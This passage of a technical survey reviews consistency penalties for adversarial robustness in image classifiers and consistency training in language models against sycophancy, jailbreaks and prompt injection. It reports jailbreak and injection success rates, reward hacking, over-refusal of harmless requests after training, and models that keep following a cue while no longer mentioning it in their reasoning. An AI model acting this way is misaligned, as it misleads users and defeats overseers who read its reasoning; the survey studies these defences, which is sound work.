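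- **Local compactness** is the distance between the features of an image and those of its attacked copy.
- **Global compactness** is a weighted distance between the features of two clean images. The weight is 1 if they share a class and about −0.01 if they do not, so training pulls classes together and pushes different classes apart.
- **The clustering terms** act on the predictions. One penalises uncertain predictions, and the other is the KL penalty from VAT. They are meant to keep the decision boundary in the gaps between clusters.

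The global compactness term widens the gap between classes, while the local compactness term limits how far an attack can move an image towards that gap. The two terms are much like the two parts of the safe radius in the margin theorem. Bui and colleagues argue that the local term alone might let the features spread out and lower accuracy.

The global term also has a weakness when used alone, because the network can sometimes lower it just by enlarging all its features. With ten equally common classes, about one pair in ten shares a class, so the average penalty is 0.1 times the mean distance within classes minus about 0.009 times the mean distance between classes. When the mean distance between classes is more than 11 times the mean distance within them, the penalty is negative, and enlarging the features makes it more negative. The local term opposes this because enlarging the features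 also moves attacked copies farther from their originals.

The ablation used only MNIST and added the terms one after another. Under 40-step PGD with ε = 0.325, slightly more than the 0.3 used in training, robust accuracy was 88.1% for adversarial training alone. Adding the local term raised it to 91.43%, then the global term to 94.52%, and finally the clustering terms to 94.96%. Clean accuracy stayed between 99.27% and 99.41%. The global term thus added 3.1 points to a network that already had the local one, but Bui and colleagues did not test the global term on its own.

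On CIFAR-10 they tested only the full method, with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

| Network and baseline | Clean: baseline → ADR | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, adversarial training | 67.86% → 69.09% | 33.12% → 37.67% | 18.73% → 22.58% |
| Small network, TRADES | 71.37% → 69.0% | 35.84% → 39.68% | 18.01% → 26.7% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 78.84% → 78.43% | 44.08% → 44.72% | 41.20% → 41.43% |
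| ResNet, TRADES | 83.27% → 82.02% | 37.52% → 40.17% | 35.05% → 37.70% |

The gains nearly disappear for the ResNet with plain adversarial training. The small network's larger gains warrant more caution, because it was the only CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty on uncertain predictions, and very confident predictions can make PGD fail. Bui and colleagues found similar gains with two other iterative attacks, but both also rely on gradients. AutoAttack was not yet standard, and without results from it or a gradient-free attack, gradient masking could explain part of the improvement.

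### Optimal transport in GLOT-DR

GLOT-DR (Global-Local Optimal Transport based Distributional Robustness) compares a whole batch of clean images with a whole batch of attacked ones. *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Le and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for several tasks, including adversarial defence. It generates several attacked copies of each image at once, moving them towards a higher classification loss and a larger change in predictions while a repulsion term keeps them apart. A local penalty then compares each copy with its original, using the average of the KL divergences in both directions.

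The batch-level penalty is an optimal transport distance, which is the lowest total cost of moving one set of points onto another. The cost of moving an attacked image to a clean one is the squared distance between their features plus half the difference between their predictions. Any clean image can be the destination, so the penalty is weaker than one that compares each attacked image with its own clean version. Suppose two photographs of dogs have the one-dimensional features 0 and 1, and an attack moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. Comparing each with its own clean version gives an average squared distance of 0.81. Optimal transport matches 0.9 with 1 and 0.1 with 0, which gives an average squared distance of 0.01. The penalty can therefore be small when the attacked dogs occupy the same region as the clean dogs, even if individual dogs have swapped places.

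Phan and colleagues want attacked images to move only towards clean images of the same class, but their published formula would not achieve this. It multiplies the transport cost by 1 for pairs of the same class and by 0 for all others. Moving an image towards the wrong class would therefore have zero cost, and the optimal plan would include such moves wherever possible. Preventing them requires a very high cost for pairs of different classes, or a separate transport problem for each class.

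On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255, GLOT-DR had 84.13% clean accuracy and 49.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. In Phan and colleagues' own runs, plain adversarial training had 83.36% and 49.00%, and TRADES had 81.64% and 49.77%. GLOT-DR was therefore about as robust as TRADES, with a difference of 17 test images in 10,000, and its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher.

The paper tests the two terms separately only on tasks other than adversarial defence. In domain adaptation, a network learns from labelled images of one kind and must classify unlabelled images of another. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from three sources, average accuracy was 84.3% with the global term alone, 85.4% with the local term alone and 87.8% with both. In semi-supervised learning on CIFAR-10, the global term added about one point and lengthened training by about a quarter. Aligning two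 sets of images is a natural way to handle a change of source, so these gains may not carry over to attacks. The global term's contribution to robustness has not been measured.

### Local against global in the LSP experiment

Wei and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of local and global variants. They trained CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training and applied the LSP penalty either to each image's nearest neighbours or to random examples from the whole data set. They then tested the networks against attacks with a radius of 2/255.

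| Comparison examples | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | 6.26% | 3.68% |
| Random, from the whole set | 93.56% | 21.26% | 44.17% |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.22% | 28.00% | 62.53% |

Nearest neighbours did better than random examples under both PGD and CW, and Wei and colleagues conclude that preserving local structure is the better choice. But random examples still produced about 69% of the local variant's gain under each attack. The Lipschitz argument for LSP cannot explain this, because it depends on neighbours that lie close to the image. Most of the measured gain must have another source, such as the knowledge of images that the penalty transfers from MoCo. TRAIN somewhat supports this reading, since it also improves a network by copying another network's layout.

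The comparison may not establish that the local variant is better. With two neighbours instead of eight, its accuracy under PGD was only 12.94%, well below the random variant's. Raising the penalty weight β from 1 to 5 also lowered the local variant's PGD accuracy, from 28.00% to 15.51%. For the random variant, Wei and colleagues report a single result and no separate search for the best β, so a better setting might close the 6.7-point gap. That gap is also smaller than the 12-point difference between their two PGD results for LSP with squared error.

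AutoAttack was much stronger than PGD against the local variant, but Wei and colleagues did not run it on the random variant, so the ranking of the two could change. The CW results are weak evidence because CW was a weaker attack than PGD on these networks. The test also covers only one data set, at a quarter of the usual radius, so it cannot show which variant would work better with adversarial training.

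Nor can this result settle whether global penalties in general are worse, because the methods use "global" for different comparisons:

| Method | What the global part compares | Uses class labels | Test under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSP, global variant | Distances to random training images, with those in MoCo's features | No | CIFAR-10, PGD and CW at 2/255 |
| ADR | Clean images with others of the same and different classes | Yes | MNIST, added after the local term |
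| GLOT-DR | The attacked batch with the clean batch | Yes | Full method only |
| TRAIN | The layout of the attacked batch with a standard network's layout of the clean batch | No | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |

A network can satisfy one of these penalties and violate another. For example, tight, well-separated classes are ideal for ADR's global term, but they would raise TRAIN's penalty if the standard network placed cats closer to dogs than to lorries. Only TRAIN has been tested against AutoAttack both with and without its structural term, and it has no local variant for comparison.

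### Related work in 2025 and 2026

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) examined whether a stable layout goes with robustness. They trained 45 small MNIST networks with three single-step attacks at five strengths, then measured how often an attacked image still had its clean original among its ten nearest clean images. Networks trained on what they call the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy when tested on that attack, but on average across all three attacks, they kept the original among the ten nearest least often. At the highest strength, they did so 30% of the time.

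Much of this disagreement comes from attacks of unequal strength. Their ℓ∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so usually only one pixel moves by the full ε, whereas FGSM moves nearly every pixel that far. At the same ε, an undefended network lost 5.5 points of accuracy under their attack and 23.2 under FGSM. When Ismalej and colleagues tested both kinds of network with the strongest FGSM attack, the FGSM-trained networks did better on both accuracy and geometry. They lost 33 points of accuracy, compared with 72 for the others, and their features moved less. A stable layout may therefore be a useful sign of robustness, but no network in these experiments was trained to preserve one.

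Other recent methods preserve different relations. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) found that logit pairing improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images, so it instead penalises changes in the relative sizes of one image's logits. *TopoReformer* (2025) protects text-recognition systems with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input. The autoencoder is trained to keep features such as the loops and connections of letters. It cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged.

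Reference models have also been used with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. Adversarial training on one data set can make CLIP worse at classifying images from others. *AGFT* (2026) therefore uses the original model's class probabilities as the target when training on attacked images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how well such training preserves the original relations by comparing the original model's output on a clean image with the retrained model's output on the attacked copy, using 500 images from each of 15 data sets.

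Matching CLIP's probabilities preserves the differences between an image's similarities to the class descriptions, because the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is 100 times the difference between the corresponding similarities. If an image is 0.02 more similar to "a photo of a cat" than to "a photo of a dog", CLIP gives the cat about 7.4 times the probability. The image's distances to other images can still change.

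## Consistency training in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pixel value can change by 1/255, but there is no equally small step from one token to another, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A consistency penalty for text therefore needs a different definition of neighbouring inputs from one for images. One option is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts its tokens. Another is to pair prompts that differ only in something irrelevant to the right answer, such as the user's guess.

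### SMART: small changes to word embeddings

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, perturbed embeddings during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one task. A large model easily overfits when the task has few labelled examples. Their penalty is the one from virtual adversarial training, with an ℓ∞ limit and the KL divergence taken in both directions:

β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) + KL( f(x + δ) ‖ f(x) ) ]

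Here x is the embeddings of a sentence, and ε is only 10⁻⁵. The search starts from random noise and takes one gradient step about 100 times longer than the ball's radius, then projects the result back into the ball. Most entries of the perturbation end up at the edge of the ball, so the search is close to a single gradient-sign step. SMART also penalises differences between the model's predictions and those it would make with a running average of its earlier weights.

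Jiang and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On RTE, a task with about 2,500 training examples that asks whether one sentence implies another, SMART raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 63.5% to 71.2%. Either part of the method alone gave nearly all of this gain. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6%, and most of the gain disappeared without the smoothness penalty. In December 2019, a version also trained on several tasks at once scored 89.9 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The previous leader, T5, scored 89.7 with about 30 times as many parameters.

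The only robustness test used ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.9% when the model trained on ANLI alone. But ANLI is a fixed data set, and nobody searched for sentences that would fool the SMART model specifically. An attacker also has to change whole tokens, which moves the embeddings much further than 10⁻⁵.

### Matching the answer to a clean prompt

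Pairs of prompts come closer to what users and attackers actually type. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used them against biases such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Their method, BCT, starts from a clean question x and a wrapped version x′ that adds a cue, for example "I think the answer is B". The model answers x before training begins, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give that answer a to x′, by minimising

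−log p(a | x′)

Averaged over the answers the original model might give, this penalty equals the KL divergence from its output on x to the trained model's output on x′, plus a constant. It therefore has the same form as the penalty in TRADES, except that the target is frozen, so the trained model can't minimise it by answering every prompt alike. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo against one bias, which reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks and by an average of 37% for biases not used in training.

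Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind paper, applied BCT to jailbreaks as well. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play, so that a model that would refuse the bare request complies. They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations instead of its answers. ACT minimises the average of

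‖ h(x′) − h₀(x) ‖²

where h₀(x) is the original model's activation vector for a token in the clean prompt and h(x′) is the trained model's vector for the same token in the wrapped one. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens with which both prompts end, because training on all positions was unstable.

A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the wrapped prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophantic answers from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised it to only 65%.

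### Results on Gemma and Gemini

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions with an added user preference for a wrong answer. They tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. One baseline, DPO, trains the model to prefer the answer it gave to the clean prompt over the one it gave to the wrapped prompt. The other fine-tunes the model on "stale" answers from an older model. The table gives the share of questions on which the model did not choose the suggested wrong answer.

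| Model | Untrained | Stale answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

ACT and BCT did about equally well, and neither lowered accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions by more than 2.5 points. Training on stale answers lowered Gemini's accuracy on those questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

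The jailbreak data came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues kept the 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the bare request but complied with the wrapped one. They tested attacks on two other collections, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and used XSTest and WildJailbreak to check whether the model still answered harmless requests that look harmful. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

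| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Stale answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but the BCT-trained model refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. With some other BCT settings, the model refused fewer harmless requests but also resisted fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had virtually no effect on responses to harmless requests. The model's XSTest score fell by eight points after ACT, but that is a difference of only seven of 86 prompts, too few to tell whether ACT had an effect.

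The two methods also changed the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart while making the answers agree. Applying both to Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

### Fixed wrappers and adaptive attackers

Irpan and colleagues built their wrapped prompts once, before training, whereas adversarial training searches for new examples at every step. They kept only the wrappers that worked, which selected harmful neighbours, but only for the original weights. Their test mixed familiar and unfamiliar wrappers without reporting the results separately, and no attacker adapted to the trained model. The 2.9% figure is therefore comparable to an error rate on a fixed set of altered images, not to an error rate under PGD.

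Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, added such an attacker by using reinforcement learning to train a second language model against each defended model. They counted a jailbreak as successful if any of 40 attempts at a harmful request worked. The defended models all write out their reasoning before they answer. The table shows jailbreak success under fixed and then adaptive attacks.

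| Model | Untrained: fixed → adaptive | ACT: fixed → adaptive | BCT: fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 94% | 4.5% → 1% | 0.0% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 0.0% → 0% | 18.4% → 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 2.4% → 14% | 51.0% → 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5% → 88% | 11.2% → 33% | 14.3% → 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 1.0% → 0% | 0.0% → 15.3% |

Both methods gave real protection against this attacker, and ACT gave more, the reverse of the result on Gemini. A likely reason is that BCT must imitate a long chain of reasoning, while ACT acts on the few tokens just before the reasoning starts. When Shah and colleagues replaced the reasoning with that of an undefended model that had complied, the ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models complied. ACT lowered accuracy on MMLU by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with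 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT.

The adaptive attacker was not a worst-case search either. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, its 40 attempts succeeded less often than the fixed prompts did. Against Phi-4-reasoning with BCT, it succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had trained on but only 6% of the others. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who can use the model's gradients, although such attacks are the standard test for image defences.

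Consistency training did much worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model is processing. On one benchmark, fixed injections succeeded against Qwen3-8B 0.7% of the time with ACT and 2.5% with BCT. An adaptive attacker with eight attempts per example succeeded on 59.3% of examples with ACT and 94.4% with BCT. Against Gemma-4-E4B-it, the adaptive attacker succeeded on more than 96% with either method. Extra attempts account for part of the increase, but the low rates under fixed attacks were as misleading as they had been for adversarial logit pairing.

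In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) changed which answers the penalty compares. The model being trained answers the wrapped prompt itself, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that answer as if it had followed the clean prompt, so the training responds to the model's current mistakes. The wrappers still come from a fixed set. With this method, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 0% of new requests for Qwen3-4B and 1% for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 12% and 4% with BCT. BCT also reduced GPT-OSS-20B to single-digit accuracy on three tests of general ability.

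The size of this advantage is uncertain. Han and colleagues report an average failure rate for BCT of 13% in their abstract but about 5% in their results. Shah's group, which shares two authors with Han's, found 30% for BCT on Qwen3-8B with a similar attacker, so the failure rate depends heavily on the details of training and attack.

### Cues that are sometimes right

Image defences assume that a change within ε never alters the correct class. A user's suggestion, however, may be right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this with four methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two were BCT and ACT. A third, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The fourth matches how often the model gives the suggested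 answer.

All four penalties made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much. This follows from the objective, since a model can minimise each penalty by ignoring suggestions entirely. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct. These mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of suggestion without making the model better at telling them apart.

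The protection also depended on the cue's position. Every training cue came before the question. For cues of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the harmful influence when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. The model had become stable mainly where the penalty had compared its outputs. Training BCT with cues in several positions extended its protection to cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the protection against cues at the front.

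Some of BCT's benefit did not come from consistency. On Gemma, a control that fine-tuned the model on its own answers, without any cues, achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in cue-following on the main test. On Llama, the same control increased cue-following.

### Consistent mistakes and hidden influence

A penalty that uses a model's own answers as targets can also spread the model's errors, as virtual adversarial training does when its virtual label is wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave and then applied consistency training. ACT raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, though BCT's effect varied widely between runs. These models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, whereas Irpan and colleagues had started from models that usually answered such prompts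 well.

The result was the opposite for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. ACT reduced it by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many unstable forms, while agreeing with the user is a single, stable habit that consistency training can reinforce.

Language models can also satisfy a consistency penalty with useless answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a model for answering paired political prompts in the same tone. Used alone, this reward led the model to hedge or refuse on both sides, so the method adds a second reward for helpful answers.

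Another problem is that a model can stop mentioning a cue while still following it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. After BCT, the model's written reasoning mentioned the cue much less often in these cases. BCT trains the model to reproduce reasoning written without the cue, so it penalises any mention of the cue. Anyone who reads the reasoning to detect bias would then miss cases where the model still follows the cue.

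Their alternative, the fourth method in Gupta's comparison, matches only the rate at which the model chooses the suggested answer. Let p be that rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it. Each sampled response to the cued prompt earns the reward

−(p − p₀) · (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. If p = 0.4 and p₀ = 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14, whatever the reasoning mentions. On types of cue absent from training, this method reduced cue following as much as BCT on Llama-3.1-8B and more on GPT-OSS-20B, and the models kept mentioning the cues about as often as before or more often. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but 256 sampled responses for each. On the cue used in training, GPT-OSS-20B still became less likely to mention it.

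## The choice of distance between outputs

VAT and TRADES measure the difference between two outputs with KL divergence, while logit pairing uses squared error. All the common measures are zero when the outputs agree, and they differ most from one another when the change in output is large, as it is in a successful attack.

### One example under seven measures

Let p be the network's class probabilities for a clean image and q its probabilities for the attacked copy. Besides KL(p ‖ q), a penalty can use:

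- reverse KL, which is KL(q ‖ p);
- symmetric KL, the average of the two directions;
- Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m), where m is the midpoint of p and q;
- squared error;
- L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences;
- cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between p and q.

Suppose p = (0.9, 0.1). A weak attack moves q to (0.6, 0.4), which leaves the predicted class unchanged. A strong attack moves it to (0.01, 0.99).

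| Discrepancy | q = (0.6, 0.4) | q = (0.01, 0.99) | Upper limit over all p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.23 | 3.82 | None |
| Reverse KL | 0.31 | 2.22 | None |
| Symmetric KL | 0.27 | 3.02 | None |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Squared error | 0.18 | 1.58 | 2 |
| L1 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1 |

KL grows about 17-fold between the two attacks, squared error ninefold and L1 threefold. If the attack pushes the output further, to (0.0001, 0.9999), KL doubles to 7.96 but squared error rises only slightly, to 1.62.

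The two directions of KL penalise different mistakes. KL(p ‖ q) is large when the attacked output q gives almost no probability to a class that was likely on the clean image, and KL(q ‖ p) is large when q gives substantial probability to a class that was very unlikely on the clean image. TRADES uses KL(p ‖ q), but *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes a TRADES-type penalty with KL(q ‖ p). In knowledge distillation, where p is the teacher's output and q the student's, *ABKD* describes KL(p ‖ q) as too relaxed, because the student spreads its probability too widely, and KL(q ‖ p) as too aggressive.

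There is little direct evidence on which direction of KL divergence suits adversarial training. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) compared the two while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Reverse KL did clearly better, but the paper measured both directions between Dirichlet distributions, which also represent how much evidence supports the model's probabilities. A KL penalty on the ordinary softmax probabilities brought only a modest gain.

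Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric in p and q, and *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) describes its behaviour as lying between the two directions of KL. However, *SoftCLIP* (2023), which trained CLIP-style models without attacks, found that Jensen-Shannon divergence made training unstable and used symmetric KL instead.

For small changes, these distinctions disappear. When q is close to p, KL in either direction is approximately

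½ · sum over i of (p_i − q_i)² / p_i

and so is symmetric KL, while Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of that. VAT's search for the worst direction uses only this quadratic approximation, so it would find the same direction with any of the four. Choosing between them matters only when an attack has already changed the output substantially.

Squared error lacks the division by p_i, so it gives much less weight to unlikely classes. The difference is large on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *THAT* (2021) points out that hundreds of classes with near-zero probability can dominate the TRADES penalty there, although they hardly affect the prediction. Suppose a network gives one class a probability of 0.7 and shares the remaining 0.3 equally among the other 999. An attack leaves the 0.7 unchanged but raises about half of the small probabilities by 80% and lowers the rest by 80%. The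 KL divergence is about 0.15, most of what the weak attack produced in the two-class example, while the squared error is about 0.00006.

### How large changes affect the gradients

A network learns from the gradient of the penalty, so an unbounded penalty need not produce unbounded updates. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, derive the gradient of KL(p ‖ q) for each set of logits. For the attacked image's logit for class j, it is

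q_j − p_j

which always lies between −1 and 1. For the clean image's logit, it is

sum over k of p_j · p_k · (Δ_jk − Δ′_jk)

where Δ_jk is the difference between the clean logits for classes j and k, and Δ′_jk is the same difference for the attacked image. Logit differences have no upper limit, so this gradient has none either. The penalty's unbounded growth therefore acts on the clean prediction.

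The next table shows the size of the gradient on the first class's logit as the attack lowers that class's probability from 0.6 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. A step of gradient descent raises this logit on the attacked image and lowers it on the clean one.

| Discrepancy | Attacked logit | Clean logit |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.30 → 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.16 → 0.61 → 1.03 |
| Reverse KL | 0.43 → 0.07 → 0.001 | 0.30 → 0.89 → 0.90 |
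| Jensen-Shannon | 0.08 → 0.02 → 0.0005 | 0.05 → 0.11 → 0.11 |
| Squared error | 0.29 → 0.04 → 0.0004 | 0.11 → 0.32 → 0.32 |
| L1 | 0.48 → 0.02 → 0.0002 | 0.18 → 0.18 → 0.18 |

KL is the only measure in the table that keeps correcting the attacked output when the attack succeeds completely. The others lose almost all their effect on that output, because softmax is nearly flat when a probability is close to 0 or 1. They still pull the clean prediction towards the attacked one, and reverse KL does so almost three times as strongly as squared error.

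KL's effect on the clean prediction can also outweigh that of the classification loss. In the example, with β = 6 and q = (0.01, 0.99), the penalty lowers the clean logit with a gradient of about 3.7, while the classification loss raises it with a gradient of 0.1. The network can reduce its loss on such an image most easily by becoming less confident about the unaltered version.

Such conflicts may contribute to the unstable TRADES runs. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* tracked the gradients of one run through the 195 updates of the pass in which it first became unstable. The gradient of the KL term spiked in individual batches, and the overall gradient changed direction abruptly at the same points. These gradients were taken with respect to the weights, so they also depend on how sharply the logits change with the weights, and they do not show that the KL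 formula alone caused the spikes.

The danger is smaller early in training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that the classification loss on clean images dominates TRADES during the first epochs, which keeps the gradients fairly stable. Its theoretical analysis does not guarantee that they stay stable later, because its bound for TRADES relies on a separate assumption about KL and is not comparable with its bound for plain adversarial training.

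### SCORE's objection to constant predictions

Pulling the clean and attacked predictions together makes sense only if they should agree, and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that in general they should not. Let t(x) be the true class probabilities at x, meaning how often each class occurs among inputs exactly like x. These probabilities can vary within the ball. For example, an animal might have a 90% chance of being a cat in one image and 70% in a slightly blurrier one.

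In this notation, the usual robust objective is to minimise

E[ max over x′ in the ball of KL( t(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ]

This is an invariance objective, because the target t(x) stays the same for every x′. Pang and colleagues propose an equivariance objective, in which the target changes with the input:

E[ max over x′ in the ball of KL( t(x′) ‖ f(x′) ) ]

Pang and colleagues call their measure self-consistent robust error (SCORE). A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero. Under the invariance objective, the same network generally has a positive error and is not the best solution. Pang and colleagues consider this a paradox and blame it for much of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

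They illustrated it with a one-dimensional problem in which they knew t(x). They trained a small network on 60,000 examples, with an attacker who could move each input by up to 1. The network converged to a curve flatter than the true one under the invariance objective, but matched the true curve closely under SCORE.

#### A bound that needs a true distance

On real data, nobody knows t(x′), and minimising SCORE directly would require its gradient with respect to the pixels. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this gradient with generative methods, but the estimates were too noisy to use. Their way around the problem is to replace KL with a true distance D, meaning one that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For any x′ in the ball,

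D( t(x′), f(x′) ) ≤ D( t(x′), t(x) ) + D( t(x), f(x′) )

Let I be the invariance objective measured with D, and let C be the average over the data of the largest distance between t(x) and t(x′) in the ball. Taking the maximum over the ball and averaging gives the upper bound below, and rearranging the triangle inequality gives the lower one:

| I − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ I + C

C depends only on the data. Lowering I, which needs only labelled examples, therefore lowers an upper limit on SCORE.

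KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In the earlier example, going from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) and then to (0.01, 0.99) gives KL divergences of 0.23 and 2.09, a total of 2.32, while the direct KL divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.01, 0.99) is 3.82.

This does not rule KL out, however. Pang and colleagues extend their bound to convex functions of a distance, such as squared error and Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose square root is a distance. They also use Pinsker's inequality, which states that KL is at least half the squared L1 distance, to show that KL-based training limits SCORE as well:

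| SCORE − C | ≤ √(2 · I_KL)

where SCORE and C use L1 distance, and I_KL is the invariance objective with KL. The theory therefore permits squared error but does not prove that it works better than KL.

#### The over-smoothing prediction

The lower bound implies that training can make the network too smooth. If I falls below C, the network is smoother than the true probabilities, and SCORE must be at least C − I. For example, if C = 0.12, lowering I to 0.02 means that SCORE must be at least 0.10.

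Pang and colleagues observed this in their one-dimensional problem with Euclidean distance, where C was about 0.12. Both I and SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 updates. Once I reached about 0.12, it kept falling while SCORE began to rise. They suggest that the same process could explain robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training that Rice and colleagues found, but they do not present this explanation as conclusive. Testing it on photographs would require C, which nobody can calculate for them.

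### Squared error in place of KL

Pang and colleagues first compared eight measures in plain adversarial training, where D compares the correct label with the attacked output. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three learning rates. For each measure, the table shows the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Discrepancy | Clean | PGD | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
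| Squared error | 80.59% | 54.63% | 0.1 |
| KL | 82.74% | 53.02% | 0.1 |
| Euclidean distance | 77.98% | 52.74% | 0.05 |
| Squared L1 | 81.49% | 52.00% | 0.05 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 81.27% | 51.85% | 0.05 |
| L1 distance | 70.02% | 47.76% | 0.01 |
| Square root of Jensen-Shannon | 68.50% | 46.49% | 0.01 |
| ℓ∞ distance | 65.65% | 46.36% | 0.01 |

The true distances, which satisfy the theorem most directly, performed badly. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these distances grow slowly with the size of the error. Squaring the L1 distance raised clean accuracy by 11 points. At a learning rate of 0.05, squared error reached 83.38% clean accuracy and 54.01% accuracy under PGD, beating both KL's best PGD result and its clean accuracy.

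PGD can misrank measures that produce different loss surfaces, so the AutoAttack results are stronger evidence. The first two rows below are averages over five runs. The other rows use a million generated images, and their KL baselines are networks published by another group.

| Network and training | Clean: KL → squared error | AutoAttack: KL → squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, plain | 82.46% → 82.13% | 48.39% → 49.41% |
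| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% → 83.50% | 49.14% → 49.44% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, TRADES | 85.97% → 88.10% | 60.73% → 61.51% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, TRADES | 86.94% → 88.57% | 63.58% → 63.74% |
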